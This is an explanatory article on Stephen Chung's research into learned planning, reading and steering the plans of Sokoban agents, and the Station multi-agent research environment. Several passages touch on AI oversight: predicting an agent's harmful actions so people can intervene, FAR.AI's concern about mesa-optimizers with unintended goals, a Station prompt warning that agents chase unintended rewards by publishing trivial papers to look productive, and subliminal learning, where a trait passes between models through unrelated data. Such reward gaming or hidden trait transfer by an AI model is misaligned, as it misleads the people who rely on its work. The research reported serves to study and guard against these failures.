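Chung and colleagues expect learned planning to eventually surpass handcrafted planning, as learned methods did elsewhere in machine learning once data and computing power became plentiful. They think the advantage will be clearest for agents that work in many different environments.

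Hanna and Corrado (2025) point out in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* that Thinker's agent learns how to think but not when, because the number of thinking steps is fixed. They also prove that, in a simple model where thinking only delays the reward, a perfect policy would never stop to think. Planning is useful in that model while the agent still acts imperfectly without it, so an agent should be able to stop planning when it has nothing to gain.

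*Dynamic Thinker*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wang on joint work with Jerry Xia, Chung and Amy Greenwald, added this ability. The agent gets an extra action, "finish search", and receives a small penalty for every step. Wang tested it on a knapsack problem, in which the agent picks from nine items to get the most value within a weight limit, and compared it with the best of six fixed search lengths. On the standard version of the problem, with a penalty of 0.002 per step, the agent scored 0.933 with about 3 search steps per decision, while the best fixed-length agent scored 0.900 with 9.

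Dynamic Thinker did better in 18 of the 23 combinations of task and penalty that Wang reports. It lost at the highest penalty on both versions with a bonus for a perfect solution. On the version with the larger bonus, it also lost at the three lowest penalties, including zero, where searching longer carried no penalty. Choosing when to stop searching is evidently hard to learn. These were toy problems with an exact simulator, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a learned model.

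Later work with language models suggests that access to a world model does not help much by itself. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle text and images try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. In Sokoban, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 14%, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 3% to 0%. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in every Sokoban task and solved only 3%. Across the four interactive tasks, most models did worse with the simulator, and forcing them to use it lowered scores further. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents need training in when and how to simulate. This fits Chung's argument, though the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

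*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provided that kind of training. Its language-model agents learn how many steps to look ahead in a learned text model of the environment. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the trained agent succeeded 85.07% of the time with one of the underlying models. RAP, which uses MCTS and had no training on the task, succeeded 27.86% of the time. An untrained version of Imagine-then-Plan, which is a fairer comparison with RAP, reached 35.71%. A trained agent that learned to predict its environment but did not look ahead before acting reached 82.80%, so the lookahead itself may have added little.

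Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, count Thinker and Dynamic Thinker among the closest relatives of their method, but they keep MCTS, a handcrafted search. Their agents play games such as Pac-Man and Tetris in real time, so the game moves on while they search. Thinker learns how to use a fixed amount of search, whereas this method trains a small network to decide how long each search should last. A reflex policy acts in the meantime. In all five games, this beat every fixed search length.

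## Can people read an agent's plans and predict what it will do?

Chung, Niekum and Krueger argued in 2024 that predicting an agent's dangerous actions would give people time to intervene. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light to shorten the trip. Predictions would also help in ordinary traffic, because it is easier to share a road with a car if you know which way it will turn.

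Most research on safe reinforcement learning tries to make the agent safer by changing its training or overriding its bad actions. Niekum co-authored a 2018 paper on one such method, shielding, which blocks actions that would break a set rule. In the 2024 paper, the trained agent stays unchanged, and a separate network, the predictor, forecasts what the agent will do. Chung and colleagues see such forecasts as a last resort to use alongside the other safeguards.

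### Two forecasts and two methods

The experiments used Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In one task, the predictor had to name the agent's next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. It estimated

P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+5} | S_t, A_t)

where S_t is the present state and A_t is the action the agent has just chosen. Knowing the policy is not enough to compute this, because the actions depend on future states that nobody has seen yet.

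In the other task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and the predictor estimated the probability that the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored these forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted events that happen with the share of actual events that the predictor predicts. A predictor that always answered "no" would score zero.

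As a baseline, the predictor saw only the current state and action. Two approaches gave it more information. The inner-state approach added what the agent computed while choosing its action. The simulation approach ran the agent in a learned world model for five steps and added the result. In their conference slides, Chung and colleagues compare the inner-state approach to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in a Matrix-like world to see what it does.

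They compared four kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it plans | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Handcrafted search in a learned model | The rollout its search visited most |
| Thinker | Learned search in a learned model | All its rollouts, with the tree representation |
| DRC | Seems to plan, with no explicit model | Its hidden state at every internal step |
| IMPALA | Does not seem to plan | The last convolutional layer of its network |

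Chung and colleagues trained each agent on 25 million transitions, or single steps of play. They trained the predictors on up to 50,000 further transitions and tested them on another 10,000. All the world models had Thinker's design, but the researchers also trained them to match the real screens directly, so that they would keep details that don't affect the reward, such as the blue square.

### Plans or simulations?

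With 50,000 examples, the predictor for MuZero correctly predicted all five actions 40% of the time from the state and action alone, and 87% of the time when it also had the plan. Adding the plan improved predictions for Thinker by a similar amount. MuZero searches again at every step, so it could drop its earlier plan, but evidently it mostly follows that plan.

The hidden layers of DRC and IMPALA brought moderate gains, though the slides by Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's "minimal". DRC's gain could come from hidden plans, or the layers may describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation could also account for the gain from IMPALA, which is not supposed to plan. This experiment could not separate the two explanations.

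For the blue square, plans from MuZero and Thinker again helped a good deal, but the hidden layers of DRC and IMPALA did not. The square had no effect on the reward, so those networks probably did not represent it. This matters for safety because designers may leave something important out of the reward. The agent's own network may then fail to represent it, but people can still train a world model to do so.

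When Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA in an accurate world model, the resulting forecasts beat those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The model was very close to the real game, and the agents always took their most probable action, so the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one went on to do. An agent can therefore be predictable without a readable plan if the simulator is good enough.

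The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, because an agent that looks five steps ahead at each of five simulated steps needs a model that works ten steps ahead. They therefore never compared plan reading with simulation on the same explicit planner, and part of the difference in results may come from the agents rather than the methods.

An accurate model is also a lot to ask for outside a puzzle game. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment under three conditions that made the model unreliable:

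- They shrank the model's network. In one example it predicted that a box would go through a wall, and it lost the blue square.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions, at random, with doing nothing. The model could predict only one future, so the character gradually faded from its predicted screens.
- They displayed the character up to one step from its true position. The character then vanished from the predictions altogether.

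Accuracy on the next five actions generally fell less with plans than with simulation. An agent can make and follow a plan even if the screens it imagined are wrong, since a search like MuZero's only needs good estimates of rewards and values. A simulated agent has to react to those wrong screens, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. Results for the blue square were mixed, probably because a plan can contain the right actions even when the model no longer tracks the square. These tests used one trained agent of each kind, compared with three in the main experiment, so their results are less certain.

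The self-driving car's actions would be hard to predict. Chung and colleagues note that simulation may not work there, because the model would have to predict raw camera images. The predictor also needs examples of the dangerous act to learn from, and records of ordinary driving may contain very few.

They also warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything wrong. This becomes a serious problem when the predicted event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is about to run a red light in one of every 10,000 moments, and that a predictor catches every case but also raises the alarm in 1% of the safe moments. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. The paper's other stated limitation is that its experiments covered only one environment, Sokoban, and four algorithms.

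### How DRC works

DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the most puzzling of the four agents. It has no world model or search procedure, yet it solves more Sokoban levels if it has to stand still for a few steps before it starts. It could be planning or following a set of complicated rules of thumb. Bush investigated which in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with Chung and Usman Anwar as joint second authors.

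DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose memory is called the cell state. In a ConvLSTM, this memory is arranged in a grid. For an 8-by-8 Sokoban board, each layer of Bush's agent stored 32 numbers per square and updated them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The agent had three of these layers and ran through them three times before each move. Each run, called a tick, carried out three layers of computation, so the agent performed nine in sequence per move. Its memory then carried over to the next move.

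### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They looked for the plans with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it computes

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score wins. The probe has to be simple, because one that could solve the puzzle by itself would reveal nothing about the agent. The main probes here saw only the 32 numbers for a single square and had 160 parameters.

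They tried to read two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Some answers can be guessed from the board, so the researchers also trained probes on the board alone, and these did far worse than probes trained on the network's activations. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its forecast for each square at the matching place in its memory.

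Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected paths, usually leading from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Several paths grew at once over the ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. The plans became more accurate when the agent stood still for five steps, or 15 extra ticks.

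This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. MuZero's search only goes forward. If there are b choices at each step and the solution is d steps long, a simple forward search may have to examine about b^d sequences, compared with about 2 × b^(d/2) from both ends. With four choices and ten steps, that is roughly a million against two thousand. DRC does not list sequences one by one, so these figures only illustrate why working from both ends can pay. It also updates every square at once, which lets it extend many paths in parallel. (When AI agents in the Station tried to rediscover the paper's findings, they missed this one, as Du and Chung report.)

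### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plan to see whether the behaviour would follow. To make the network represent answer k at some square, they added the probe's own weights to the activations there:

new g = g + w_k

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to reach the boxes or for a box to reach its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested it on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and repeated the test with random weights of similar size for comparison.

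| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random weights diverted the agent too. The trained probes still did much better, though their advantage was least clear for the box's route in layer 1. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route, which is hard to explain if the added weights only interfered with single moves.

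The plans also became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that DRC's hidden state contains plans, which the 2024 experiment could not establish. In that experiment, the hidden state helped the predictor only moderately. One likely reason is that the plan shows which way a box will go from a square but not when, while the predictor had to give five actions in exact order. Bush's agent had also trained for 250 million transitions, ten times as many as the agents in the earlier paper.

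Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet, a network without memory, and of forward-only planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They leave open whether agents of any kind would learn to plan in any environment.

### What did FAR.AI find?

A team at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, studied the same kind of agent at about the same time. The two projects were not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both and the FAR.AI team credits Bush's group with inventing the square-by-square probes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early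 circles disappeared, so the agent was probably circling to get more time to compute. This fits the theory of Hanna and Corrado, in which an agent learns to "think" because changing its internal state leads to better actions later.

Altering the agent's planned path had much less effect here than in Bush's experiments. The agent followed the altered direction 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 43.7% for altered box directions. The weaker effect on the path is probably due to the choice of levels. In ordinary levels, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent has to go, whereas Bush's levels left only the agent's route undecided. Taufeeque and colleagues could also steer the agent's path in a simple level like Bush's.

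They considered it proven that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They were more cautious about whether it searches, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism and found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, which form 32 channels, and many channels stand for a direction of movement. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of paths. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

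The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles add negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path until the dead-end route weakens and another can replace it. If two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. So the network holds alternatives at the same time, at least briefly, and the weights now support Bush's reading of the process as bidirectional search. The same pattern appeared in four other training runs.

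Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier probes for also picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Judging by their figures, this matters mainly for the agent's own path. Direct edits to the channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the probe. For boxes the gap was small, 86.3% against 82.5%. A probe could therefore predict an agent's actions well and still be a poor tool for changing them.

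FAR.AI studies the Sokoban agent because of a worry about mesa-optimizers, networks that develop their own goals during training, which may differ from the intended ones. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe a long-term plan to detect such networks automatically and correct their goals. The 2025 paper presents the Sokoban agent as a harmless example. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the path channels do not record how long a path is. The agent tends to choose shorter paths only because they connect first. Whether this counts as the agent's own goal depends partly on the definition. The way the agent chooses paths does differ from the training objective, but the difference only concerns how a network ranks routes in one puzzle.

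### Does this extend to other agents?

Anokhin, Chung's co-author on Thinker, has since used Bush's probes to study how a network's depth affects its plans. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared Sokoban agents with two and four layers. The four-layer agent had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves and performed almost equally well. An early reading of an agent's plan may therefore miss much of what the agent will do, especially if its network is shallow.

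There are also signs of planning outside puzzles. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in agents that forage in a more natural environment and have no world model. For example, they return to known places and explore where they are uncertain. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some language models represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it. This ability grew with size in the Qwen-3 models they tested, of up to 14 billion parameters. Even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes, though the leading models of 2026 are much more capable and may differ.

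### What has Chung said about AI safety?

Chung has said little in public about safety outside these papers. Chung lists AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as the last of four research interests on an older Cambridge scholarship page, and among the primary interests on a personal homepage. Chung's Cambridge lab profile leaves it out, and the newer scholarship profile covers planning and scientific discovery but doesn't mention alignment or safety. A web search for both Stephen Chung and Ming Hay Chung found no posts by Chung on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two sites where many AI safety researchers publish.

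The clearest statement is in the 2024 paper, on which Chung was lead author. Chung and co-authors argue for predicting an agent's actions so that people can see a harmful one coming and step in. Bush, Chung and their co-authors add that understanding how planning arises inside networks is important now that reinforcement learning is producing language models that reason and correct themselves. These arguments don't include a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Krueger has stated a concern about human extinction, but working with Krueger is not evidence that Chung shares it.

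## What has Chung done with language models and AI-driven science?

In 2025 Chung worked with Wenyu Du and Jie Fu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory to apply the Thinker algorithm's idea of redesigning the environment to language models. Their paper, *Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow*, introduces the Thinker task, which trains a language model to answer maths questions. Unlike the original algorithm, the task has no world model.

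In the usual form of this training, the model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response the same credit. A model that follows several dead ends, checks one line twice and then reaches the right answer becomes more likely to repeat all of those steps. Chung and colleagues think this is a likely reason such models ramble. A critic model could in principle judge each token separately, but they cite studies in which this worked no better, perhaps because the critic wasn't accurate enough.

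### Four steps, each with its own reward

The Thinker task breaks the answer into four steps within one conversation. It is inspired by dual process theory, which distinguishes quick intuition from slow deliberation in human thinking.

1. **Fast answer.** The model has 1,000 tokens to answer, and earns 1 if it is right.
2. **Verification.** With up to 6,000 tokens, the model decides whether the fast answer is correct, and earns a reward for judging correctly.
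3. **Slow answer.** A prompt tells the model that its fast answer was wrong. It has another 6,000 tokens to find a different one, and earns 1 if it succeeds.
4. **Summary.** After a correct slow answer, the model condenses the reasoning into 1,000 tokens.

The verification reward has to stop the model from always giving the more common verdict. If p is the recent share of correct fast answers, a correct "yes" earns 1 − p and a correct "no" earns p. When p is 0.3, a model that always says yes earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average, and so does one that always says no (0.7 × 0.3). A model that always judges correctly earns 0.42.

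The summary has a reward in two parts:

R = 1 (if the summary reaches the same answer) + c · log P(summary given the fast-answer prompt)

Here c is a small constant. The second part penalizes a summary that the model would be unlikely to write as a fast answer, such as a bare number with no working. Some models still wrote almost nothing, so summaries below a minimum length (such as 300 tokens) get a reward of zero. This step is meant to train the fast step on what the model worked out in the slow step.

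No reward passes back to an earlier step, so a correct final answer adds no reward for a bad first guess or a careless verification. This is a coarse remedy because all the tokens within a step still share one reward, but the short limit on the fast answer helps by leaving little room for dead ends.

During training, the answer key determines whether the model goes on to the slow step. In use there is no key, so this depends on the model's own judgment of its answer, and it can abandon a correct answer that it has misjudged as wrong.

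Chung and colleagues trained two models on 129,000 maths questions and compared them with the same models trained in the usual way. Each run took about a week on 16 A100 graphics processors. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 27.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 45.9% to 49.8% for a version of that model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The first model's fast answers alone scored 26.8%, so more than half of its gain over the conventionally trained model came from better fast answers.

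Both models have 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. DeepSeek-R1 itself, from early 2025, has 671 billion. A gain of three or four points at this size is weak evidence of how the method would affect a leading model.

Chung and Du published the paper under the name DualityRL, but their later papers use the name Dualverse AI. Dualverse AI's home page as of February 2026, *Building a New Reality for AI Discovery*, lists both as founders and doesn't mention DualityRL. Dualverse AI may be the same venture under a new name.

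### What is the Station?

In the newer Harding profile, Chung presents Dualverse AI's main project as an extension of the doctoral work on environments, with many agents instead of one. In *The Station*, Chung and Du (2025) describe a miniature research world in which language-model agents read each other's papers, run experiments and publish results without a central program assigning the work. They reason that discovery needs freedom and accumulated insight, and that a good environment for it is one that human researchers would also enjoy.

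The version that Du and Chung used in October 2026 runs six agents at a time, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Time passes in ticks. In each tick, every agent reads a message from the Station and replies once, though a reply can contain several actions.

What an agent can do depends on the room it is in. In the Research Center, it describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a coding assistant writes and runs the program. In the Archive Room, it can submit a paper to an automatic reviewer, whose instructions follow NeurIPS workshop guidelines. Accepted papers stay there for later agents to read and cite. Agents can also send private mail, post on a public forum or talk in a common room.

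An agent runs for at most 150 ticks. It spends the first 20 cut off from the other agents and their papers, presumably so that it can form its own ideas, and it may leave once it reaches 90. A successor running on the same model can join its lineage and inherit its name and private notes. Noesis III, for example, can read everything that Noesis I and II left behind. A departing agent can also write the instructions for its successor. Long projects would be difficult without some arrangement like this, because each agent's conversation fills up at around 300,000 tokens, and the agent must then continue from a summary.

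### The first results

The November 2025 paper tested the Station on problems with a clear score. One was to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The Station's agents reached 2.93957, less than a tenth of a percent above the 2.93794 reached by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. Chung and Du still single out this result in their December revision.

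Another task was batch integration, combining measurements of single cells from different experiments without mistaking technical differences for biological ones. The agents' method used an idea from another field and adjusted to how densely the cells cluster. It scored 0.5877, against the previous best of 0.5867, but did worse on the human datasets. The lead is too small to call the method better in general.

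An agent trained for 45 minutes with a method from the Station solved 94.9% of Sokoban levels, about the same share as the Thinker algorithm had solved after days of training.

Such records tend not to last. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that AI agents set new records on 11 open problems within about two months of the March 2026 launch of EinsteinArena, a platform where agents build on each other's solutions.

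### Which open problems did it solve?

Chung's Harding profile also credits the Station with solving open mathematical problems that other AI systems had not solved, but does not name them. The likely source is a paper from August 2026. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports runs on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems, as well as new infinite families for Book Ramsey numbers. (These numbers concern how large a network can be before any two-colouring of its links must contain a certain pattern of triangles.)

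The best candidate for Chung's claim is Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. For each whole number k, a split has some number of pairs, one number from each group, whose difference is k. The problem asks how small a split can make the largest of these counts, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. A good split gives an upper bound on the answer, while a lower bound requires a proof that no split can do better.

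AI systems had been lowering the upper bound by small amounts. AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924, a system called TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 and EinsteinArena's agents reached 0.380871. The lower bound, according to the reference page *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, was 0.379005, set in 2022. Wesley reports that the Station improved it substantially, which the other systems had not done. The problem is still not solved, because the exact constant is unknown.

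The claim holds less well for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, and EinsteinArena's agents had already reached 604 by May 2026. The Station's agents found new exact arrangements of 604, which only matched the record.

The agents also found a new infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, and a Kakeya set in a space built on it contains a line in every direction. Mathematicians want these sets to be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had already produced new constructions in three, four and five dimensions, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The other two results were records for the discretized Kakeya needle problem and the sign uncertainty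 problem.

Wesley released the agents' dialogues, proofs and checking code, so mathematicians can test all of this themselves. Discussion on Hacker News was mostly about the idea. One commenter proposed keeping the final mathematical check outside the agents' control but letting them invent their own prizes, journals and rules for sharing computing time, then comparing the results with the present design's. Others were amused that the agents get "holidays", when they put their work aside and respond to random prompts. The stated purpose of the holidays is to encourage open-ended thought, so they aren't evidence of a view about the agents' welfare.

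### Can it do research without a score?

In all these problems, a program can check whether one answer is better than another, which is not true of most research. In the October 2026 study, Du and Chung examined what happens without such a check. They expected that agents might misjudge what human researchers would find valuable and might drift towards questions because they were easy.

They added two mechanisms to counter this. One agent becomes the Supervisor and can no longer run experiments or publish. Every other mature agent must submit a research proposal to the Supervisor and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor may not suggest topics and is instructed to reject nearly every request to change direction early.

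The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each mature agent every 50 ticks and prompts it to review its own work as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews whatever model the agent normally runs on, because Du and Chung had found GPT agents more rigorous. One prompt includes a warning that agents often chase unintended rewards, for example by publishing trivial papers or building endless diagnostic tools to look productive.

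For the main test, Du and Chung took three papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for oral presentation. They gave the agents each paper's question and materials, such as a trained model, but withheld the findings and cut off web access. One was the paper on emergent planning that Chung co-wrote with Bush. Another, by Golowich and colleagues, shows that a language model's outputs for one text can be approximated by combining its outputs for other texts. The third, by Sharma and colleagues, explains how recurrent networks store and forget information over time.

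Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the papers' findings into 11, 12 and 10 items. The Station ran three times on each task, for 300 ticks. After each run, a separate agent wrote three reports, and GPT-5.5 graded every report three times. An item counted only if the report stated it and backed it with evidence.

The comparison systems were OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent delegates work to other agents, and AI Scientist-v2, which follows a central search procedure. The table gives the average share of findings recovered.

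| System | Emergent planning | Language-model outputs | Memory in recurrent networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Station, 100 ticks | 72.4% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 61.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
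| AI Scientist-v2, GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |

On the planning task, the Station's agents found almost all the results on reading the network's plans with probes. They did less well at changing those plans and at explaining how the network forms them, where they missed its bidirectional search. The other systems often started by probing for unsuitable things and never recovered.

The recurrent-network task is an example of the streetlight effect. Agents had to train their own networks, and they spent much of their effort on improving memory scores, which gave them a measurable target, although the original paper was about how forgetting happens.

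### How far can these figures be trusted?

The gap between the Station and the other systems is too large to be noise, and computing budget doesn't explain it. Du and Chung matched the systems by hours of experiments, so Codex used only 3.3 to 4.3 million output tokens on the planning task, about half the Station's 7.5 to 9.0 million. But the Station had already recovered 72.4% after 100 ticks, when it had used only 3.2 to 3.5 million. On the recurrent-network task, AI Scientist-v2 used several times as many tokens as the Station and found almost nothing.

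The cause of the gap is less clear. The Station mixes three families of models, while each comparison run used only one, and the workflows differ in many other ways. Du and Chung say they do not attribute the result to decentralization.

Du and Chung tested the two new mechanisms only on the planning task. They removed both at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The Station still recovered 57.9% of the findings, three times the best competing score, so most of its lead there must come from something else. The average project also shrank from 67.0 ticks to 55.5, but a drop was almost guaranteed without a Supervisor to enforce the 60-tick minimum. They also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of Meta Reflections, but they give no matching figure for ordinary moments, so this doesn't show that the reflections caused it.

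The row for 100 ticks fits poorly with the idea that persistence helps. An agent can complete at most one 60-tick commitment in that time, yet the next 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points on average, well within the margin of error. Perhaps agents used the later ticks to work on questions outside the original papers, which this test would not measure.

The grading seems sound on the planning task. One of the planning paper's authors, unnamed in the study, graded six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the automatic grades on 64 of 66 items. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six reports came from systems that recovered very little, so many of the items were probably easy to mark as missing. The grader was also not a complete outsider, and nobody made the same check on the other two tasks.

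Choosing the items also involved judgment. Du and Chung fixed the list in advance and published it, which limits the risk of bias, but another researcher might have divided the papers differently.

Some of the findings could have been in the models' training data. The planning paper came out in April 2025, and the models' knowledge cutoffs fall between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung respond that the other systems used much the same models and did badly, and that asking the models directly for the findings did not produce most of them. This is good evidence that the agents didn't merely recite the paper, but training on it could still have helped them decide where to look.

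The agents also made 24 research proposals that went beyond the planning paper's findings, and one of that paper's authors rated them. Three quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. This may be the study's most informative result, because the agents had to choose good questions themselves, which they did not have to do in the rediscovery test.

### Two tasks with no paper to rediscover

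Du and Chung also ran the agents once on each of two questions that had no target paper, then looked through the results for promising findings. One question was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model through unrelated data. For example, a teacher model with a preference for cats produces lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers develops the same preference.

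The student learns through LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the add-on's "rank", which sets its capacity, was intermediate. Todd Nief and colleagues had reported this independently. The agents also found that limiting the add-ons to the early layers can strengthen the transfer, which Du and Chung believe is a new finding. At rank 128, a student with add-ons in all its layers named cats 4.43% of the time, slightly below the untrained model's 5.72%. With add-ons only in the first 14 layers, the figure rose to 30.23%. Du and Chung repeated the test with four other animals, and the early layers worked better every time. For eagles, the figure rose from 2.79% to 64.79%.

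Du and Chung qualify this result themselves. In July 2026, Lawrence Feng showed that the advantage of a middling rank disappears when the learning rate is tuned for each rank and there is enough data. The agents may therefore have worked around a poorly tuned set-up, and it isn't yet clear how much of the early-layer effect would remain with better tuning.

The other question was why models that handle images describe things that aren't there. The agents proposed halving the output of the MLP component in the network's last two layers while the model reads the prompt, so that learned language patterns would be less likely to override the image. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 percentage points, from 88.37% to 89.17%, while another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 12.7 points. Guo and colleagues reached a similar method and explanation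 at about the same time.

Du and Chung conclude that a substantial gap remains between agents and human researchers. They write that human guidance could narrow it, but research that depends on such guidance is hard to scale up, so they would rather improve the environment. Dualverse AI has also been looking for partners, and on its home page it offers scientists in other fields free resources to try the Station on their own problems.
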